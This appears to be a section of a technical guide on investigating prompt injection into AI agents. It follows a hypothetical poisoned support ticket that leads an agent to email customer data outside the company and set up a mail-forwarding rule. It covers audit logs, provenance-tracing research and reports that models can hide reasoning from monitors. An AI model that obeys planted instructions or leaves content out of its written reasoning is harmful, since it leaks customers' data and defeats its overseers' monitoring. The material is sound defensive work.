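In a test with 30 poisoned entries, recovery that relied on detectors looking for suspicious content scored only 0.036. The detectors were built to spot injection phrases and leaked secrets, but the entries were plausible false statements. Records of where entries came from, and the ability to roll back, worked much better. No automatic method that spared useful memory could handle a harmful instruction inside an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source, because deleting the entry would also lose the genuine fact. *memorywire* sends those entries to a person.

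*MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memories are harder to detect when they become harmful only in combination or after a particular trigger. In the Coalition for Secure AI's memory playbook, software looks for suspicious entries by their content. The team then suspends access to the affected part of the memory, compares the entries with earlier harmless ones, deletes or relabels the bad ones and, if necessary, resets the agent. These steps are reasonable, but the finding suggests that the team should begin with everything the exposed sessions saved, whether or not it looks suspicious.

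Deleting the bad entries may not undo their effects. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent using ServiceNow had the same mistake about a screen label in three memories, which were a raw observation, a conclusion from it and a short answer. A repair method deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong answer. A full reset led to a different wrong answer because the agent lost useful context. The two methods that worked both replayed the task. This is a single case, but it suggests restarting any work that the support agent began after reading its poisoned note.

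Before replaying anything, the team should disconnect the agent's real tools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, warns that an agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat irreversible actions, such as sending an email. As of mid-2026, only 27 of the 435 works the survey covered offered any way to roll back, and none reported how well recovery worked or what it cost.

A company can make the next clean-up easier by limiting what enters memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping notes based on outside text in a separate area until the surrounding software approves them, and allowing only simple, structured entries into trusted memory. Agents would remember less, but a support agent can probably manage with only a customer's language and product version.

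### Keeping the text out

After the clean-up, the team has to restart the jobs it paused, and any of them could bring the text back. A sync job finds T-4821 in the ticketing system but not in the index, and adds it again. Software that builds memories from old conversations may write the same note again, and restoring a backup can undo the whole clean-up.

The company therefore needs an exclusion list that every such job checks before it copies anything. The list should include each ticket or document's number as well as its hash, because even a small edit changes the hash but not the number. For web pages, the list should include the address and some distinctive wording, since the same text may appear at other addresses.

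To test whether the removal worked, the team should:

1. Look up T-4821 by number in every index and memory store.
2. Repeat the searches that used to return it, asking for 50 results instead of the usual five, in case a chunk has only dropped down the ranking.
3. Start new sessions on an isolated copy of the agent and give it tasks that should trigger the planted rule, such as another billing complaint.
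4. Repeat all of this after the next full sync.

The third test needs a comparison, because an agent may avoid a bad action by chance or take it for an unrelated reason. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, After-DeleteBench, that compares agents that have had information deleted with agents that never had it. A company can do the same by running the cleaned agent alongside a copy made from a snapshot taken before 09:02. If only the cleaned agent tries to send customer data, some trace of T-4821 remains. The survey notes that the trace could be in a current plan or a cached summary, where a search of the memory store wouldn't find it.

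A company can test deletion before an incident by putting a harmless document with a made-up phrase into a shared folder, waiting for the index to pick it up and then deleting the document. If the phrase is still searchable a week later, the company knows it can't rely on deleting a source to remove its indexed copy.

### When quarantine should be automatic

Automatic quarantine protects agents until a person can review the item, but false alarms will also hide genuine records. The company may be legally required to keep some of those records, including complaints and invoices. So the software should only hide items from agents, leaving staff access unchanged and deleting nothing. Even then, an agent that can't see a customer's earlier complaint may give that customer a bad answer.

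Attackers could also trigger the quarantine on purpose to control what a company's agents can see, as in these hypothetical examples. Someone who wanted to delay an invoice could put an obvious injection phrase in it. A contractor with permission to comment on the refund procedure could put one in a comment and stop the agent from issuing refunds. Or an attacker could send a thousand crude injections to tire staff into releasing items without reading them, then send a subtle one.

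Quarantining does less damage if the software hides only what the suspicious person wrote. It can hide a contractor's comment on a procedure and leave the procedure available. If somebody has changed the procedure, agents can keep using the last approved version while its owner checks the edit. The software can hide all of a ticket that a stranger submitted.

Hidden items need a review deadline, but they shouldn't become available automatically when it passes, or an attacker would only have to wait. An overdue ticket should go to a more senior employee. When hundreds of similar items arrive together, staff can review them as a group, but they should still read any that differ from the rest.

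### Releasing the material

If the alarm was false, a reviewer can release the exact version they checked. Any later edit should trigger a new check. The reviewer needs to see the raw text, including any hidden text. The document's owner should also be able to challenge a quarantine. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that a meaningful challenge requires access to an item's origin, its known copies and the status of the clean-up.

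After a confirmed injection, agents should get a clean replacement instead of the original. For a shared document, the owner approves the replacement. Someone who didn't work on the clean-up then checks that the team has disabled every copy it found and that the removal tests passed before and after a sync. If one copy is still unaccounted for, the company could let agents read the replacement but keep the affected agent's memory switched off.

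Staff have handled the complaint through the new ticket, so T-4821 never needs to go back to the agents. The original can stay in the evidence store until the investigation and any legal duty to keep it have ended.

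## Reconstructing events from source-system logs

Keeping agents away from T-4821 doesn't undo what they did after reading it. Investigators reconstruct those actions mostly from the agent trace, which contains prompts, retrieved material, tool calls and results, and from source-system logs. These logs are the audit records of the systems the agent read or changed, such as the mail server or customer database.

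Investigators could also ask the agent what happened, but its answer is the weakest evidence. The model generates that answer from a context that may still contain the injected text, which may include an instruction to hide the attack. Even without such an instruction, the answer may be plausible but wrong, especially if the platform has since replaced the early part of the session with a summary.

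The agent trace is more reliable because ordinary software writes it. But it records the agent's requests and the replies it received, which can differ from what happened. Suppose the agent requests a refund, and the connection fails just after the payment provider sends the money. If the agent tries again and succeeds, the trace shows one failure and one success, while the provider's log shows two refunds.

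The source-system log is better evidence of a change than the trace because it comes from the system that made the change, and the agent usually can't edit it. An agent with administrator rights might be able to turn logging off, so investigators should check for changes to the log settings. However, the mail server's log shows only that an account sent an email at 09:04, while the trace shows that the agent had read T-4821 two minutes earlier. An investigator therefore needs both records and a way to match their entries.

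### Fields for matching the records

| Field | Use | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time, with time zone | Puts events in order | A change from before ingestion may look like a result of it |
| Agent and user identity | Separates the agent's actions from an employee's | An employee may get the blame |
| Session | Finds the calls the agent made with the planted text in its context | Calls from unaffected sessions get mixed in |
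| Object and version | Identifies the exact text the agent read or the record it changed | Somebody may have edited the text since |
| Call identifier | Matches one tool call to one log entry | Investigators have to match on account and time |
| Arguments | Show the recipient, amount or new value | An email to a customer looks like an email to a stranger |
| Result | Separates completed actions from failed or blocked ones | An attempt may look like a leak, or a leak like an attempt |

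The call identifier makes matching easiest, but the agent platform creates it, so a business system may not have it. A mail server, for example, gives each message its own identifier. A company that writes its own connectors can link the two by passing the call identifier to the mail server or by saving the mail server's identifier in the trace.

The Coalition for Secure AI's list of what to log covers most of these fields but omits the version of each retrieved document. The Coalition also recommends keeping the logs of connected systems, such as web servers and databases, and deciding, while designing the AI system, how long to keep them.

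### What Microsoft 365 Copilot records

Microsoft 365 Copilot creates an audit record when someone uses it. According to Microsoft, the record lists the user, the time, the application, any agent involved and its version, and the files, emails or other resources that Copilot accessed. For each resource, it gives the type of access, such as reading or modifying, and whether the action succeeded. A true-or-false field also shows whether Microsoft's software detected an indirect prompt injection in that resource. A true value could lead an investigator straight to the injected source, though the detector may miss some injections.

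The records described in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* have identifiers for the conversation and its messages, but no field for a tool call's arguments. In one sample record, an employee uses Copilot inside a Word document. The list of accessed resources is empty, and the document appears in a separate field for where the employee was working. An investigator therefore has to search both fields to find everyone who used Copilot on a poisoned document.

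The audit record also leaves out the text of prompts and responses. Soto explains in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that Microsoft did this deliberately, because prompts can contain confidential information that an intruder using a hijacked administrator account could otherwise collect from the log. Investigators with the right permissions can get the text through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal and compliance investigations. Soto found its exports very detailed but slow to set up, so a company should practise one before it needs the evidence. Microsoft says a separate tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text" for agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, so it may not always succeed.

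New records take time to appear. Microsoft says records for email, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams are typically searchable 60 to 90 minutes after the event, and records for other services may take longer. *Control 1.21 — Adversarial Input Logging*, an unofficial playbook for financial firms, gives a delay of up to 24 hours for Copilot's records. A team that searches soon after someone reports T-4821 could find nothing and wrongly conclude that the agent did nothing, so it should repeat the search the next day.

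That playbook includes an invented case in which Copilot reads a board document with hidden text and drafts an email listing the firm's ten largest clients. The team collects 13 kinds of evidence, including Copilot's audit records, within 98 minutes of the employee's request. By the playbook's estimate, some of those records might not have arrived by then. Its advice to save the results of every query is sound, because the data may later move to storage that is slower to search. The employee never sent the draft, and the mail log would be the best evidence of that.

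Microsoft's standard audit service keeps records for 180 days. That may be too short to trace planted text that sits in a form or an agent's memory for months before it takes effect. Records for other companies' AI applications also last 180 days, but they exist only if the customer has turned on pay-as-you-go billing for them.

### Microsoft's June 2026 playbook

Microsoft's playbook for investigators, *See What Happened*, organises these records into a sequence called scope, context and signal. Investigators first establish who used which AI service and when. They then look at what the service accessed and whether that was normal. They consider alerts, such as a suspected prompt injection, last.

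According to TechInformed, the playbook uses Copilot's activity records to build a timeline. The files, emails and calendar items in the timeline show the "blast radius", or how much data the incident could have affected. The playbook treats a jailbreak flag as a possible signal, not a confirmed attack. It also suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but warns that heavy users and automated workflows can produce the same pattern. Neither test would help much with T-4821, because the jailbreak flag applies to the user's prompt and the agent could leak a customer list in a single email.

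The queries for agents are more relevant. They list agents that can call outside tools and agents that people can use without signing in. When nobody has to sign in, it may be impossible to link an agent's actions to a named person. For services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the playbook looks for cases where a model revealed a credential and someone listed access keys within an hour. That would be a good reason to investigate, but the two events could be unrelated.

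To follow the playbook, a company needs several Microsoft security products, an administrator's permissions, and data collection turned on beforehand. Microsoft warns that searches of one important table, CloudAppEvents, return nothing if the company hasn't deployed the service that fills it. An empty result could mean that nothing happened or that the activity wasn't recorded. The team can find out which by asking Copilot a harmless question and checking later whether it appears in the table.

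### Gaps in the Copilot log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to reproduce the problem. Michael Bargury, who later investigated the Cline attack, had reported the same flaw a year earlier.

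When somebody opens a file in SharePoint, the log normally contains a file-access entry. When Copilot reads the file for them, there is a Copilot entry instead, so an investigator who found that entry blank had no file-access entry to check it against. Korman was worried about dishonest employees, but planted text could perhaps have contained the same request. EchoLeak had already shown that planted text could stop Copilot from citing a source.

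Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) then tested the fix once by asking Copilot for a summary without a link, the kind of request that had caused the problem. This time the audit record listed the files. The article also describes a second record in the user's mailbox, which lists the files Copilot consulted and contains the text of the interaction. Copilot audit records from before the fix may be incomplete.

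Searches can also omit records that the log contains. In late 2024, Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* reported that a widely used search command returned only 120 records unless the user added a particular option, even when many more matched. The command did not warn users that the results were incomplete. Archives that companies built with it may still be missing records.

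### Google Workspace and Amazon Web Services

Google keeps separate logs for its Gemini assistant and for the products Gemini reads. Google (2025) announced that Gmail's log would include a "message content accessed" event for Gemini, so an investigator can compare Gmail's record with Gemini's. Google's *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery* (2025) announced a way to copy Gemini's logs into a database, where a company can match them with logs from other systems.

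Log coverage depends on the product and the date. Audit logs for Gemini Notebook only began rolling out on 3 September 2026, and their export to the database is off until an administrator turns it on (Google, 2026). The company's Workspace edition also affects what an administrator can search, according to Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*.

Google says that administrators can't delete log entries, which protects the evidence if an intruder takes over an administrator's account. Administrators also can't change how long entries are kept, so a company has to export anything it wants to keep longer. Google warns that some events may arrive late or, in rare cases, never appear.

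Amazon Web Services' CloudTrail logs requests to its cloud, including the identity that made each request, the time and many of the request's parameters. By default, it logs administrative actions but not reads of individual stored files. To have a record of which files an agent read, the company must turn on and pay for that logging before an incident.

### What a company's own agents record

A company that builds its own agents must decide what to record in the trace. Many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It records each step as a span and defines a type of span for tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and the call identifier, but makes the arguments and result optional. Prompts and model outputs are also not recorded by default because they are large and often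 sensitive. With these defaults, the trace might show that the support agent called the email tool at 09:04 but not whom it wrote to.

For live systems with a lot of content or sensitive data, the standard suggests storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. This lets a company restrict who can read the text without losing it. The standard does not yet define a common format for those references. Companies often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but it could leave out the call an investigator needs. Companies should keep every trace that includes a write.

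OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* says that a data source's identifier should be the one the AI system uses, not the database's own name for it, so investigators may need a list that translates between the two to match a trace to other logs. It also allows developers to shorten recorded messages, which could remove a planted passage from the record of a long ticket.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identity, the agent's version and the conversation. TinyFish points out that the agent fields identify which software ran but not who authorised it to act. For T-4821, the company would have to add a field for the person or automatic trigger that started the session.

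The standard is also still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, and a span for document retrieval first appeared in 1.40. Software already using an earlier version is supposed to keep that format unless someone switches it. An older agent may therefore have no standard record of what it retrieved, and a query that works on one agent's trace may find nothing in another's.

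### Reconstructing T-4821

Suppose the company's records are good enough for a full reconstruction. The team withdrew the message to the billing agent before that agent read it, so only the support agent was involved. Six of its sessions were exposed. One opened the ticket at 09:02, three found the ticket's text through the search index, and two loaded the memory note. The team suspended all six at 11:30.

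In each session, the team looks for the injection point, which is the log entry where the planted instructions first entered the context. After those points, the agent trace lists 58 calls to business systems, of which 47 were reads and 11 were writes. The source systems, however, show 12 writes. (These counts leave out memory notes and messages between agents, which the team dealt with during the quarantine.)

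The team has copied the changes from every source-system log into one table, `source_writes`. It has put the agent platform's tool calls into `trace_calls`, and the six sessions with their ingestion times into `exposed_sessions`. This query compares them:

```sql
SELECT w.logged_at, w.system_name, w.change_made,
       w.object_id, t.session_id
FROM source_writes AS w
LEFT JOIN trace_calls AS t
  ON t.call_id = w.call_id
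LEFT JOIN exposed_sessions AS e
  ON e.session_id = t.session_id
WHERE w.account = 'support-agent'
  AND w.logged_at BETWEEN '2026-11-10 08:52'
                      AND '2026-11-10 11:40'
  AND (t.call_id IS NULL OR t.called_at > e.ingested_at)
ORDER BY w.logged_at;
```

The query starts with every change that the support agent's account made that morning, allowing ten minutes on either side in case the clocks differ. It then looks for the tool call that made each change. The last condition keeps changes that a session made after reading the planted text, along with any change that has no matching tool call.

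`LEFT JOIN` keeps a change in the results even if the trace has no matching call. An ordinary join would have returned only the 11 rows that matched the trace. Starting from the trace and looking up each call in the source systems would also have missed any change without a matching call.

| Change | In the agent trace | In the source-system logs | Matching user request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine routine changes | 9 | 9 | Yes |
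| 09:04, email to an outside address | 1 | 1 | No |
| 09:31, new phone number on a customer's record | 1 | 1 | No |
| 10:17, mail-forwarding rule | 0 | 1 | No |
| Total | 11 | 12 | |

The team shouldn't clear the nine routine changes just because somebody asked for a refund and the agent issued one. Planted text could have changed the amount or the account that received the money. Investigators need to compare the arguments with the request and then with the values in the source system.

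The forwarding rule is the most urgent finding because it keeps running after the agent is suspended. If the company uses Microsoft 365, a log entry from 10:17 might not be searchable until 11:47 or later, so the team should inspect the mailbox's current rules instead of waiting for the log. In this example, the team finds the rule at 12:05, saves a copy and removes it.

The trace could lack the rule for several reasons. The platform may have crashed before saving the call, or it may have kept only a sample of calls. A tool that changes mail settings might have created the rule as a side effect of another call. Or someone else may have used the agent's account. The network address in the mail log can help distinguish these cases. An address belonging to the agent platform suggests that the trace is incomplete, while an unfamiliar one suggests that an outsider has the credential, which the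 team would then have to revoke.

### Whether the ticket caused the changes

All 12 changes that morning came after T-4821 was ingested, but users had asked for nine of them as part of their ordinary work. Timing alone is therefore not enough to show that T-4821 caused a change. Attributing the three unexplained changes to it requires evidence that connects them to the planted text.

That evidence is strong for the email. The planted passage contained an instruction to send customer data to a particular outside address, and the mail log shows a message to that address two minutes after the agent read the ticket. Investigators should check that the address doesn't appear elsewhere in the session's context and that the agent hadn't planned the email before 09:02.

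The trace has no session for the forwarding rule, but the rule's destination can still connect it to the ticket. If it forwards mail to the same outside address, T-4821 is very probably involved, although the team can't tell whether the agent or a person created the rule. If it forwards to an employee's other mailbox, it may have an innocent explanation.

The new phone number is harder to explain. The planted text didn't mention it, and agents sometimes make mistakes without any help from an attacker. The team can estimate how often by checking a sample of sessions that never read the ticket. Suppose that 2% of the writes in those sessions match no request. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 12 writes is:

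1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

One unexplained change is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The chance of three or more is only about 0.15%, so the usual error rate probably doesn't explain them. That doesn't show which of the three an attack caused. Mistakes may also come in clusters, which would make three less surprising. Whatever the cause, staff should ask the customer which number is right, because someone who controls the phone number on an account may be able to take over the account.

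Researchers have built tools that test for causation automatically, for example by removing a passage and seeing whether the model still makes the same call. Without such a tool, a careful investigator would report that the planted text very probably caused the email, that the forwarding rule is linked to it by its destination, and that the cause of the phone number change is unknown.

### What the reads say about disclosure

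An agent may not disclose every customer record it reads, but it can't disclose one that never entered its context. The reads therefore set an upper limit on what a message could have leaked. Suppose the 47 reads returned records for 600 customers, but the single session that sent the email had read only 40 customers' records between opening the ticket and sending the message. The email could then have exposed at most those 40 customers.

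However, the limit for that email is higher than 40 because the context also contained everything the session had read before 09:02. If those earlier reads included another 12 customers, the limit is 52, and a team that counted only the reads after ingestion would miss those 12. The count should also include customer data that the session loaded from memory.

The best evidence is the email itself, if the mail system has kept a copy. If it lists 31 customers, the team has confirmed disclosure for those 31 and doesn't have to treat all 52 as disclosed through that email. The team also needs to read the agent's chat replies, because a leak through an image URL, as in EchoLeak, wouldn't appear among the logged write operations.

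The forwarding rule could have disclosed all the mail it covered between 10:17 and 12:05, whether or not the agent read it, because the mail server forwards messages on its own. The server's delivery log may show which messages went out.

These limits depend on complete read logs. One search can return hundreds of records, so if the log shows only "search", investigators cannot tell whose data the agent saw. If the company had logged no reads and the agent's account could open 80,000 customer records, the limit for the email would rise from 52 customers to 80,000. Without a copy of the email, the company might have to consider notifying all of them.

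### Shared accounts, wrong clocks and missing logs

If every session uses the account `support-agent`, the mail log alone can't show which session created the forwarding rule. Two exposed sessions and five others might have been running at 10:17. If people also use the account, or the agent works under an employee's identity, a person might have created the rule, so investigators should ask them and check which device and network address the request came from. Giving each agent its own account would help, but investigators would still need a session or call identifier to tell apart sessions of the same agent.

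Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. If the mail server's clock is four minutes slow, it records the 09:04 email at 09:00, before the agent had opened the ticket. An investigator might then rule out T-4821 as the cause. The investigator can check for clock errors by comparing the times of the 11 writes that appear in both sets of records. If every matched email is about four minutes earlier in the mail log than in the trace, the investigator can correct for the difference. The customer database needs its own comparison because its clock may be right. Time zones cause similar errors, as do logs that record when an entry arrived instead of when the event happened.

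Missing entries are the hardest to find because nothing marks where they should be. The team can look for gaps in numbered records, unusually quiet periods and sessions that end abruptly. It can also check the systems' present state, as it did with the mailbox rules. If the customer database has a new phone number but the log has no entry for the change, the log is incomplete and is only weak evidence that nothing else changed. The team should record which logs it searched, the period each one covered and when it ran the search, so that later readers can tell whether it found no refunds or had no refund log to search.

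A company can find most of these problems in advance with a harmless test. An employee submits a ticket asking the agent to look up an invented customer, email a test address and create a forwarding rule on an unused mailbox. A colleague who hasn't seen the ticket then tries to list everything the agent did from the logs alone. Investigators of a real attack would probably miss any action the colleague missed.

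## Experiments on tracing tool calls back to an injected source

Investigators could tie the 09:04 email to T-4821 because the same outside address appeared in the ticket and the mail log. Many malicious calls contain no detail that is so easy to match. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. Text planted on the download page makes the agent also add the attacker's SSH key (a login credential), fetch the user's emails, verify the GitHub account and clear its own working memory.

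An investigator might notice only the last of these. A command to clear memory has no recipient or amount, so nothing in it points to the web page. But the attacker can still get in until someone traces the attack back and finds the key.

### Three approaches and their errors

One approach is to draw a graph of how the tool calls depend on each other. A data dependency exists when one call uses another's output, as when an agent copies an address from a ticket into an email. A control dependency exists when one call's result decides whether another call happens, as when an agent issues a refund only after finding the order. Software then follows these links backwards from the suspicious call. Its typical error is to produce an incomplete chain. In the T-4821 case, it would trace the email back to the ticket, but in the GitHub case it would probably find no link to follow, because clearing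 the memory used no data from any earlier call.

Another approach is to score how much each piece of text contributed to a call. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use this formula:

score = log P(call | whole context) − log P(call | context without the text)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of sending the email. The chance falls to 50% without the employee's request and to 0.3% without the ticket. Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between the original and reduced chances gives a score of 0.18 for the request and 5.3 for the ticket, so the ticket is much more likely to be the cause.

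A score connects a piece of text to one call, but it doesn't show which other calls belonged to the same attack. It can also miss text that appears twice. If the agent has read both T-4821 and a case summary that repeats its instruction, removing either one still leaves the agent with the instruction. The chance that it sends the email might fall only from 60% to 58%, which gives each copy a score of about 0.03. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several texts, though they think this is hard to do well. An agent that summarises what it reads can create the same problem by accident.

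The most direct approach is to remove the text and see whether the call still happens. An investigator could restore the session to just before 09:04, on an isolated copy of the agent with its tools disconnected, and replay the next step 20 times with the planted passage and 20 times without it. If the agent tried to send the email in 18 replays with the passage and in none without it, the passage very probably caused the email. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, the true rate of attempts without the passage could still be up to about 15%. The same test would help with the unexplained phone number. If the agent changed the number about as often without the passage as with it, T-4821 probably wasn't the cause.

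Removal tests tend to find too many causes. Deleting the customer's record would also stop the email, because the agent would have nothing to send, but the record isn't the source of the injection. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of provenance research that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A removal test measures influence, so someone still has to decide which influences were legitimate.

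### How AgentTracer works

AgentTracer, published in October 2026, tries to make that decision by comparing what the agent did with what the user asked for. An investigator supplies the agent's logs and one anomalous call. The system then works through five steps:

1. It finds the anomalous call and cuts out the part of the log between that call and the user request before it. If several calls match, it starts with the newest and stops when it finds a complete attack chain.
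2. It builds an execution graph. The nodes are the user's request and the objects that successful tool calls produced, such as web pages, emails and files. To connect them, a language model reads the reasoning the agent wrote before each call and extracts what the decision was based on. If the agent wrote that the download page required it to clear its memory, the graph links that call to the page even though no data passed between them.
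3. It builds an authorisation space, which is a structured list of what the user's request allows.
4. It checks every link in the graph against that list and marks those that don't fit.
5. It starts at the anomalous call and follows the marked links backwards until there are no more. If the path begins at something from outside, such as a web page, AgentTracer reports an injection, names the page as the injected source and gives the injection point.

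The authorisation space is the most original part. User requests are usually vague, so AgentTracer fills in the details from a knowledge base covering 11 classes of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending something. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to summarise a payroll spreadsheet if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. The user didn't mention finding and opening the file, but the knowledge base lists those steps as normal preparation for a summary, so AgentTracer allows them.

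Each call then goes through three checks. The action check tests whether the request covers this kind of operation, so deleting the spreadsheet would fail. The target check would catch a summary sent to anyone but the auditor. The constraint check covers conditions and amounts, so a call to send the summary would fail if the payroll came to only $900,000. A call fits if it passes every applicable check for at least one step of the user's task.

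Users sometimes let a document determine part of an action. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in `bill.txt`, AgentTracer lets the file supply only the payee and the amount. This limit seems sensible, but if an attacker changed the payee in the file, the payment would still pass all three checks.

A support queue has a similar weakness. With a request like "Deal with T-4821", the ticket defines most of the task, and if a ticket starts the agent automatically, there may be no human request. A company would probably have to write its own list of what the agent may do for a customer, since AgentTracer couldn't infer one from such a short request.

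### How well it did

Yao and colleagues ran attacks from two existing benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and kept the logs of the successful ones. They marked the injection point and the malicious calls in each log by hand, then tested AgentTracer on 300 logs from each benchmark. To make the search harder, they mixed the attacks into 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls from five months of ordinary activity on a Codex installation.

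| Measure | AgentDyn | InjecAgent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognised as injections | 98.67% | 96.00% | 97.34% |
| Injection point located on the exact log line | 93.33% | 95.00% | 94.17% |
| Path coverage: malicious calls that it recovered | 89.24% | 91.25% | 90.25% |
| Path precision: recovered calls that were malicious | 91.11% | 96.00% | 93.56% |

The tracing method got the injection point wrong in 35 of 600 cases. Some errors occurred because the language model misread the agent's reasoning or because the agent used two names for the same object.

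The team also compared AgentTracer with seven alternatives on 100 attacks. Two were general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, which read the logs and looked for the cause. The other five were published tracing methods.

| Method | Injection point | Path coverage | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88.07% | 93.18% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94.10% | 53.62% |
| Codex | 70% | 46.22% | 50.98% |
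| ARGUS | 70% | 80.28% | 66.79% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 44.80% | 50.20% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88.28% | 75.41% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 50.92% | 45.89% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 47.97% | 91.40% |

AgentTracer is clearly best at finding where the attack began, but the choice is less obvious for listing what the agent did. The attacks averaged four malicious calls. On these figures, AgentArmor would report about seven calls per attack and miss one malicious call in every four or five attacks, while AgentTracer would report about four and miss one in every two attacks. A response team might reasonably prefer AgentArmor's list in the first hour, because checking three innocent calls takes a few minutes, while missing a mail-forwarding rule could cause serious harm.

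The comparison may also slightly favor AgentTracer. Complete code was not available for all the rival methods, so the team rebuilt some of them from published descriptions. Every method that needed a language model used DeepSeek V4 Flash. A stronger model might score above 70% just by reading the log, and companies can easily test this.

In a further experiment, the team replaced the authorisation space with a language model's direct assessment of each call, and accuracy in identifying the injection point fell from 91% to 64%. In another, it replaced the graph with one that linked calls in the order they happened. Accuracy fell to 74%, and path coverage dropped from about 90% to 59%. Neighbouring calls may be unrelated because an agent under attack often alternates between the user's task and the attacker's.

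### The easier parts of the test

Every attack log in the main test contained a successful injection, so a program that always answered "injection" would have matched AuthGraph's 100% recognition rate in the comparison. Real teams also have to deal with strange calls that no attacker caused, and Yao and colleagues didn't measure how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute such a call to an injection in a harmless document.

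In a test on 100 AgentDyn logs with no injections, AgentTracer marked 38 of the 394 links as outside the user's request. On review, the agent had strayed from its task in 25 of the 38. The other 13 were errors, which gives a false-positive rate of 3.52% (13 of the 369 links that were within the request). The team didn't run the backward trace on these logs because there was no anomalous call to start from.

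Suppose a company ran the same checks on the 58 calls in the T-4821 example to find suspicious ones, and each call produced one link. At those rates, it would get about two false flags and three or four real departures unrelated to any attack. A backward trace could make some of these look like injections. If the agent misread a customer's honest email and changed the wrong phone number, the path would start at outside text and fail the checks, which is all AgentTracer requires.

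AgentTracer also needs someone else to identify the anomalous call first. The forwarding rule in the T-4821 case was missing from the agent trace, so AgentTracer would find no match and would not attribute the rule to an injection. A hurried reader could mistake that result for evidence that no injection occurred.

The 9,000 background calls probably didn't make the test much harder, because the first step discards nearly all of them by cutting the log at the latest user request. When the team skipped that step and had a language model search the whole history, accuracy in identifying the injection point fell only from 91% to 89%, although the analysis used 51% more tokens.

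The cut creates a different problem because it assumes that the planted text arrived after the user's most recent request. If an employee asks the agent to read T-4821 and later asks it to write to the customer, the ticket falls outside the part of the log that AgentTracer examines. Text planted in memory can take effect much later. Yao and colleagues suggest searching older logs for whatever created the memory, and tried this on 45 attacks that crossed sessions. AgentTracer found the injection point in more than 85% of them, but the team considered the sample too small to include in its main results.

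Researchers can't easily fill these gaps with a standard test. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on provenance and related subjects and found no benchmark that covers the whole path from source to outcome. They also found that few systems report protecting their traces from tampering. Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't edit the logs, so a company should store them where the agent can't write.

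### Reasoning records as evidence

AgentTracer works best with agents that write down their reasoning before each tool call. Without that text, it can use only the tool records, and Yao and colleagues expect it to do worse. Some companies won't have the text because they didn't log it or their vendor supplies only a summary.

Even a complete record may not show why an agent made a tool call. Yao and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, so AgentTracer ignores any stated decision that doesn't match a successful call. That check confirms that the call happened, but not the agent's stated reason for it. An attacker who can get an agent to send an email might also get it to write that the customer asked for one.

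The problem is likely to grow. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

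One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

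These tests used maths problems and explicit instructions from the testers, and the institute has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use. But planted text could also instruct a model to leave the ticket out of its written reasoning. Obeying T-4821 also takes very little reasoning, because the model only has to send an email, so an agent may never have needed to write down why it did.

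OpenAI's own research supports a similar conclusion. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that models with better initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some later training can also give models more control over what they write. Pachocki calls the study's measures imperfect, but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

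An investigator should therefore treat the agent's written reasoning as a lead. A mention of an instruction in T-4821 is a good reason to examine that ticket, but the ticket could still be the source even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Removal tests have an advantage here because they depend on the agent's actions rather than its written reasoning.

### Causal tests while the agent runs

Replaying a session after an incident requires the exact context and the same model, and a company may have neither. Three systems avoid the need for replay by running a causal test before each tool call runs. They are mainly defences, but their results show how well such tests work.

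CausalArmor checks only calls that could do damage, such as sending a message. It computes the contribution score for the user's request and for each outside text. By default, if an outside text scores higher than the request, CausalArmor uses a language model to clean that text and has the agent choose its action again. Many vendors don't reveal the probabilities that the formula needs, so a smaller model calculates them. The score then describes how the smaller model would react. This is good enough for a filter, but it is weaker evidence about what the agent itself did.

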